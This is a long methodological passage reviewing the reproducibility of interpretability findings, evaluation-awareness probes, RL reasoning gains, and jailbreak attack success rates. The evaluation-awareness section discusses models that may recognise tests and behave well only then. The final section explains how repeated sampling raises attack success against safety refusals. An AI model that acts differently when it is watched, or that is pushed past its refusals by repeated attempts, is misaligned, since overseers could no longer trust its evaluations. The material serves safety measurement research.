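These scores describe a single trained SAE, but training it again with another seed can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector (which detects it) and its decoder vector (which writes it back) were both paired with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

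By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two SAEs with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE still appeared in none of the SAEs trained from the other seeds. Some of these unmatched features had explanations that scored well, so a good explanation score does not show that another training run would find the same feature.

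In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These results do not contradict the lower figures, because the two studies used different models, SAE sizes and matching rules. Removing the unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

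The directions of individual unstable features changed with the seed, but together they covered nearly the same subspace, so these features were not only noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features reliably, but each run described the plane with different directions. A claim about the subspace may therefore hold under a new seed even if a claim about one unstable feature fails.

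How much the features vary with the seed also depends partly on the SAE's design. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, 5% to 12% of features were unstable. The share was less than 1% in an older design that penalises total activation, but that design reconstructed activations less accurately at comparable sparsity. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed. Retraining with new seeds therefore revealed a failure that explanation scores alone would not have shown.

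### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuit searches may likewise keep different edges that do the same job, because networks often contain redundant paths. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in which a model sees A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and should continue with D. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control, repeating each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from repeated searches within a band overlapped by 0.80 on average in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

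Their functional test asks whether edges that appear only in, say, the rare-word circuits do something specific to rare words:

1. Start with a circuit made of the edges common to all five conditions, and measure its accuracy.
2. Add the edges found only with rare words, and measure the gain on rare words.
3. Measure the gain from the same edges on the other conditions, and divide its average by the gain on rare words.

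A ratio far below 100% would indicate specialisation. The ratios averaged 81% to 97%, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions also recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits look specialised but carry out the same computation.

To check that the method could also detect differences, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method correctly found differences in function. However, the result depends on whether the evaluation keeps only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern.

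The main experiment varied the input words but kept the search method fixed, so it does not show that the circuits in Mahale's grid are equivalent. Mahale argues that they are not, because pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa near zero, but neither has a mechanism to compare. The largest circuits were right on 95% of prompts, so their kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts, and circuits that share a mechanism could still err on different prompts. A better test would exchange parts only between circuits that perform the task well, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

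Even a positive result would not support every claim. If a circuit in the early layers and one in the late layers performed the same computation equally well, an analyst could report that computation but would have no basis for telling a regulator that the behaviour comes from the early layers.

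## Re-analysis of published claims: evaluation awareness and reasoning gains

Researchers have re-analyzed two sets of published claims to see how much they depended on measurement settings. The first is about whether larger language models are better at telling a test from ordinary use, and the second is about how much reinforcement learning improves small models at mathematics.

### Evaluation awareness as a direction

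A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only then, so safety researchers want to measure this ability, which they call evaluation awareness. A common method looks for it in the activations, one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, or deployment, and average the activations over each set.
2. Subtract the deployment average from the test average. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction in activation space.
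3. Take new prompts with known labels, average each prompt's activations over its tokens, and measure how far this average lies along the direction.
4. Compute the AUROC for ranking test prompts above deployment prompts.

With only two neurons, suppose the test prompts average (3, 1) and the deployment prompts (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), and a new prompt with average activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. The method fits no weights, so probe capacity is not a setting here. Studies usually report the best layer, and some report its distance from 0.5, so that an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as 0.7. (Reversing the direction turns one into the other.)

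### Two studies with opposite trends

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The distance from 0.5 rose with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues called the trend a clear power law and suggested using it to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. The word "clear" overstates the fit, because the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size was 0.60, so size accounted for 36% of the variance. They also left out the Qwen 2.5 family, whose scores did not rise with size, citing reports that test questions had leaked into its training data.

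Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen 2.5 and tested more model sizes within each family.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC at the best layer, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
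| Llama 3.2 (1, 3) | 0.873, 0.694 |

Across these 11 models, the correlation between evaluation awareness and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55, but removing the smaller Llama and the largest Gemma weakens it to about −0.2. The table is good evidence for Manek's conclusion that there is no universal power law, but it does little to show that evaluation awareness declines with size.

Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The smaller Llama had the highest AUROC but answered at chance level, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Gemma 2 2B was right 77% of the time, more than any other model. The AUROC from a model's activations was therefore a poor predictor of how well the model could report that a prompt came from a test.

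### Thirty-six framing pairs

In both studies, the researchers had to decide which prompts "suggest a test". Noël (2026) examined this choice in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired every test framing with every ordinary-use framing, for 36 pairs. The task text was identical in all framings, so any difference between two directions from the same model must come from the framings.

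The next table shows scores for three of the pairs on four Qwen 2.5 models, expressed as distances from 0.5. All three pairs use the same test framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching the trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
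| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with size if they happened to write the top framing, but that it falls with size if they wrote the bottom one. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

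A correlation based on four points can depend on a single model, and in the bottom row only the smallest model differs from the rest. To check whether the trends were noise, Noël split the test items into halves and computed each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correction for the halved sample, so the choice of items doesn't explain the trends. But both halves used the same four models, so the check doesn't test whether a framing would give the same trend on four other models of these sizes.

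Noël then repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from another developer. Some correlations were again positive and others negative. However, in each family, most framing pairs gave a rising trend (58% in Qwen 2.5, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). This lends some support to a weak upward trend, although a researcher who used only one framing pair would still often miss it.

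The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from different items with the same framing pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.37 for directions built with different framing pairs.

### The generalizability coefficient

Noël estimated variance components for the four Qwen 2.5 models and found that consistent differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The interaction between model and framing accounted for much more, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the framing.

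The generalizability coefficient, which comes from educational and psychological testing, converts these components into a measure of how far a ranking would hold up under new framings and new items. For k framing pairs and n blocks of test items it is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf measures how much the framings reorder the models, σ²_mi measures how much the items reorder them, and σ²_res covers the rest. A framing that raises every model's score equally does not appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A coefficient of 1 means a perfectly repeatable ranking, and 0.80 is a conventional target.

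If σ²_m is set to 1, Noël's published figures imply values of roughly 47 for σ²_mf, 3.4 for σ²_mi and 4.6 for σ²_res. The formula then gives these coefficients:

| Framing pairs | Blocks of items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.64 |

With one framing pair, the error term of 47 stays in the denominator no matter how many items the researcher adds. The term is divided by the number of framings, so adding framings shrinks it. Adding items starts to matter only when there are many framings, because the 3.4 term is then the largest remaining source of error.

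Noël suggests that about nine framing pairs would reach 0.80, but this assumes that models really differ as much as their published scores imply. The published scores of the four Qwen models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over all the framings span only 0.023. A stricter calculation, which accounts for pairs that share a framing, gives 56 test framings. For OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the simple formula gave ten pairs without any assumption about published scores.

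These numbers are imprecise. Four models are very few for estimating variance between models, and the main set stops at 7 billion parameters, so it could miss differences that appear only in larger models. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. That share also depends on how varied Noël made the framings. Six near-paraphrases would have given the model a larger share. The finding that one framing pair is too few is therefore much better supported than the 0.8% figure.

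### Choices the papers did not state

Published descriptions of the method leave out details that anyone repeating it must fill in. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit these descriptions. They differed in which layers could be selected as the best, whether they skipped blank tokens, whether they shortened long prompts, and which characters marked the end of a line. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component in that analysis. During the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

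The conversation format also affects the score. Chaudhary and colleagues tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with three chat templates, and the default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

Noël also adapted the idea of a control task to measure how well a meaningless direction would score. The control keeps the prompts and the procedure but randomly swaps which prompt in each pair counts as the test. Such a direction can still score well above zero, because the score is the largest distance from 0.5 over dozens of layers. On the prompts Manek released, the random directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published results for four Qwen models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while random directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats in Manek's code Noël used. Three of the four models scored at least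 two standard deviations above the random directions under one format, but none did under both.

The test set makes this problem worse. Both published studies used the same 400 items, in which the test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A simple classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format will do well, whether or not the model represents being tested. This is probably the most serious objection, because it affects both studies and does not depend on Noël's framings.

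*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer for each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and still cites the claim that awareness grows with size. Whether 0.7 is high depends on what random directions would score on the same prompts if the best layer were also chosen for them.

### What remains of the claims

Noël found that the upward trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remained after subtracting the score expected from picking the best of many layers. The correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël did not apply the stronger correction, the random-direction control, because it would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters. Two of the released score files also seem to have their rows and columns swapped. The trend is upward only if the files are used as released, and transposing them reverses it.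 Noël takes no position on which orientation is right and has contacted the researchers. Until they settle it, the trend remains uncertain.

Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël classed this claim as "not identified" because resampling the test items moved the best layer by a median of 26% of the model's depth, and by as much as 83%. The verdict may be too harsh, since the shift in Qwen 2.5 is larger than 83%, going from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model to 2% in the 14-billion one. But when a curve has two nearly equal peaks, a small change in the data can move the maximum from one to the other. Reporting how often each layer came out best across resamples would show whether this happened.

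Noël's explanation of why the two studies disagreed is less convincing. The paper attributes the opposite signs to framing because both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced. But that range covers almost every possible correlation, so it would have contained nearly any pair of results. Both studies also seem to have built their directions from the same collection of 203 question pairs, in which case they did not choose different framings. They did test different models, and may have filled in the unstated details differently.

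The reason for excluding Qwen 2.5 looks weaker after Noël's experiment. Chaudhary and colleagues had noticed unusually high scores in small Qwen models. In Noël's experiment, the small models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. Leaked test questions should raise a model's score under any framing, so this pattern alone is not good evidence of a leak. These findings concern one way of measuring whether models can recognise tests, and don't show whether they can. The same difference-of-means method is common in research on refusal and truthfulness.

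### Thirty questions and one seed

In early 2025, many groups trained small open models with reinforcement learning and reported large gains on AIME'24, the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable these scores were in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

One question is worth 3.3 percentage points on this test. If a model answers each of 30 questions correctly with probability 0.3, independently, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is

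√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084,

or 8.4 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 8.4/√10, about 2.6 points. In practice the variation is smaller, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 5 questions, never solves 17 and solves the other 8 half the time also averages 30%, but its standard deviation is 4.7 points. For the base model in many of these studies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 28.7% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

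The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure must be the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points, and the largest in the paper's AIME'24 table is 8.9. With 20 runs per model, that gap is typically 3.7 standard deviations, so a gap of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. A single run is still far too noisy to detect a gain of 5 points.

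More runs do not remove the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. In the example with 5 easy and 17 impossible questions, scores averaged over unlimited runs would still vary between sets of 30 similar questions, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of this error.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the other settings on the small tests:

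| Setting | Largest difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Decoding temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, five compared | 8 points |

Top-p restricts each token choice to the most probable tokens, whose combined probability is p. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak scores but less stable ones. Some of the differences in the table are noise. If each average comes from ten runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, eleven equally good settings will differ by about 5 points from best to worst, and the gap will be larger for the most extreme of nine models. The top-p result could therefore be mostly chance, but the temperature result is harder to explain by chance.

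### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the decoding temperature to zero may not avoid the problem, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can only store values just above 1 in steps of about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. On graphics processors, the order of such sums changes with the number of processors and the number of prompts they handle at once.

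Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of numerical nondeterminism in LLM inference in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). In one example, the model gave "know" a probability about 6 percentage points higher than "have" on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 0.01. A single different token can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

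The experiment covered four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across these combinations was 9.15 points with BF16, 5.74 with the more precise 16-bit format FP16, and zero with the 32-bit format FP32. On the 500 questions of MATH500, it was only about 1 point with BF16. On AIME'24, it was below 2 points for two models that do not write long chains of reasoning. A result at temperature zero is therefore repeatable on one machine, but for a reasoning model on a small test, it is about as arbitrary as one random sample.

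Yuan and colleagues also report that rounding adds variation when researchers average many sampled runs, but the evidence is thin. With 16 runs per set-up, the same model's average varied across set-ups by 1.7 points with BF16 and 1.2 with FP32. With 64 runs, it varied by 0.4 and 0.7, so the more precise format, FP32, showed more variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of the same model. Even without rounding effects, that would make averages vary by about 1.6 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64. The number format seems to make almost no difference when averaging over enough samples.

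Researchers who need identical outputs can compute in FP32, which takes roughly twice the time and memory of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, which cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the running time on small batches but does not guarantee identical outputs.

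In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of systems, running 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks, 30 times each. In a sample of these set-ups, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, so they conclude that random token choice is not enough to explain the variation. Many of the models ran on commercial services, whose hardware the researchers could not control, and some strategies involve random choices of their own, so the study cannot show which of these caused the variation.

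Potatmitis and colleagues found that the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. If scores are roughly normal and the two strategies vary equally, their averages lie about one standard deviation apart, and averaging ten runs of each would put them in the right order 99% of the time. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in scores on individual questions. Another quarter was unexplained and probably comes partly from answers that change from run to run. These changes partly cancel out over a large test, so a score based on hundreds of questions needs fewer repeats than one based on 30.

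### Which reasoning gains held

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models with the same software, settings suited to each model, and ten seeds on the small tests. The table shows four models that other groups trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

| Model | AIME'24, as reported | AIME'24, re-evaluated | AIME'25, re-evaluated |
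|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's gain vanished on re-evaluation. Its reported score was 17 points, or 3.7 between-run standard deviations, above the re-evaluated average. A lucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the original evaluation probably differed in other settings too.

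DeepScaleR's gain held at about 8 points on both tests, and the standard error of each difference is between 2 and 3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME'25 and read this as overfitting to the older test. That reading is uncertain, because FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME'25 is still more than twice the standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues also remark that all the gains fall within the range of the base model's individual runs, but this is the wrong comparison for averages of ten runs, which vary much less than single runs.

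Reinforcement learning helped models more if they had not already been trained on another model's step-by-step solutions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the method, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. On AIME'25, the same methods changed the score by at most 2 points. One model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six tests, including AIME'25, where it led by 8 points.

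Gains from supervised training on worked solutions from larger models held up best. OpenThinker scored 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that supervised training was a more mature method than reinforcement learning. This seems right for small models in early 2025, but it is not evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because many of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

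### Understated baselines

A reported gain can also be overstated because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including some that reported gains from random rewards or from a single training example. (Prabhu also worked on the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues.) In most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below its score in other evaluations, and in several, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had elsewhere. Likely causes included poor prompt formats, answer-reading software that missed correct answers, unsuitable temperatures and low limits on response length.

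The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported these gains on MATH500:

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Score after training, minus 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | About 14 points |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.6 points | About 9 points |
| Random | 21.4 points | About 6 points |

The paper's starting score was about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The last column shows the gain that would remain if only the starting score were wrong. The gain from random rewards then looks much smaller, and correct rewards look clearly better than random ones.

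Chandak and colleagues compared scores from different evaluations and did not retest the trained models. Better prompts and software might have raised the trained models' scores as well as the starting scores. If they added 15 points to both, the reported gains would be accurate. The comparison shows that the evidence for the gains was inadequate, but measuring their size would require testing each model before and after training under the same settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a later study of random rewards, also states that the prompt format can substantially shift the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models.

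*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the criticised papers, included a control model rewarded only for using the right answer format. This raised the model's MATH500 score by about 29 points, so most of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected way. Rewarding correct answers on one well-chosen example added another 7.4 points. Formatting is unlikely to explain this further gain, because the two models used the expected format about equally often.

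### Later evidence on reinforcement learning

There is still no settled explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the gains were small or negative in Llama and OLMo2 models and largely disappeared on AIME 2025. One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the MATH500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers point to a detail of the training algorithm that can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, or to how capable the model was beforehand, and report gains outside the Qwen family.

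Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Mirage or Method?* that surprising results, such as learning from one example or from inaccurate rewards, depend on the model already being good at the task. They measure the model's prior ability by the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

With enough attempts at a question, the chance that at least one is correct becomes very high. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 when allowed 1,024 attempts per question. They infer that the usual training methods mostly make existing solutions more likely and rarely find new ones. The AIME result needs care because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

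*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the early improvement during training to formatting. When training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy under a lenient scoring rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper describes this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

The benchmarks may be part of the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave almost the same score as training on its test questions. Researchers can hardly use such a benchmark to tell a better method from a worse one, however many seeds they run.

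The 2025 re-evaluation covered open models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, after fairly short training runs, using tests that were small or that the models may have already seen. It gives good reason to doubt a gain of a few points reported in that period on a 30-question test, but it provides little evidence about how well reinforcement learning works in larger models trained for much longer. Even among the models it examined, DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero showed real improvements.

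## Repeated testing of safety behaviour: refusals and attack success rates

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise in a reasoning score, but the average may not be what matters in safety testing. If a model refuses a harmful request nine times and answers it the tenth time, its refusal rate is 90%, but someone who asked ten times still gets the answer. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack succeeded. This rate depends on how many responses they collect for each request, how they combine those responses, and how often the judge is wrong.

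### Refusals under different seeds and temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four decoding temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip whenever the responses to a request did not all get the same label. The table shows the share of requests that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature.

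| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

At temperature 0 the program makes no random draws, so the seed cannot cause the flips. Larsen attributes them to rounding differences on graphics processors and to noise in the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of these requests. Judge noise therefore caused at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0. If the judge were equally noisy on the other requests, this noise alone would cause about 51 of the 81 flips. This estimate is rough because requests with identical responses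 may be unusually easy or hard to judge. For Llama, the same check found only 1 case in 643, and Larsen could not run it on the other two models. The 7.8% probably overstates how often the models' own behaviour changed.

A flip also includes a change from refusal to partial compliance. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen merged it with full compliance. Flip rates also rise with the number of responses. If 5% of the responses to a request get a label other than the usual one, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% in 5 responses and 64% in 20, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of responses are not comparable.

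More flips don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses, possibly because some responses became incoherent. Much of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. Larsen based these numbers on how often the majority label of a small sample of Llama's responses matched that of the full set. At temperature 1.0, one response matched the majority label of all five 90.3% of the time, and three matched it 94.8%. Five matched it 100% only because they were the full set, so we cannot conclude from this study that five are enough.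 The majority label is also a poor target for some safety questions. A request that gets a harmful answer in two responses out of five counts as refused, although a user who asks a few times will probably get the answer.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

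1 − (1 − p)^K.

A one-shot rate counts success on a single response, and a best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | K = 1 | K = 90 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

In the middle row, the score rises from 1% to 98% without any change in the model or the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this arithmetic to criticise a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The original researchers concluded that the first method was more effective because it scored 89% and the second scored 31%. These scores do not show which method works better, because the first counted the best of 392 responses to each request (8 samples from each of 49 decoding configurations)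 and the second counted a single response. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 0.56% per response would produce a score of 89% on the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second method 392 attempts as well.

The same mismatch can make an elaborate attack look better than no attack. One large study gave each of 17 methods about 50 attempts per request, but gave the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88% and the unaltered requests scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a temperature of 2.0, the score rose to 83%. They used a different judge, so the remaining 5-point gap means little, but most of the apparent advantage came from the extra attempts.

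Some of those 160 requests also had little to do with safety, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political category against the usage policy they were supposed to violate. Answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, however many attempts are made.

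### Why best-of-K can rise when the one-shot rate does not

The study that reported the 89% figure also claimed that some decoding configurations make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this claim by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each configuration and at two additional, higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

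The explanation lies in how the probability of success varies between requests. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so most requests succeed almost always or almost never. At a higher temperature, some requests that always succeeded now sometimes fail, and many that never succeeded now have a small chance. These changes can cancel in the average, as in this invented example with 100 requests:

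| Temperature | Chance of success per attempt | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% for 20 requests, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| High | 60% for 20 requests, 10% for 80 | 20% | 99.5% |

For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is lowest when each request either always succeeds or always fails, and highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. A one-shot rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any best-of-49 rate from 20% to almost 100%.

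Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the configuration by itself does not raise the success rate, and that the increase comes from combining varied responses with many attempts. This describes the 13-billion-parameter model well, but the 7-billion-parameter model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature. Temperature also matters a great deal for someone who can try 49 times, even when the one-shot rate is flat.

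Results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the effect of unequal success probabilities in a real benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that some cases are much harder than others, and that repeated attempts on them rarely help. Developers rarely publish success rates for repeated attempts. Of four developers that VentureBeat compared in June 2026, only Anthropic did.

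Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large K, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks in proportion to K^(−a). A small a means that many requests have probabilities very close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. If R_n is the best-of-n rate from a test, the forecast for a larger number of attempts K is

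R_K ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n)(n/K)^a.

If a test finds an attack success rate of 60% with 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80% when a is 0.3 and 96% when a is 1. In the paper's experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 according to its introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used in the test.

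Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attack methods ranks higher can depend on K, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by 15. Giving both methods the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair, but the ranking may still change with that number.
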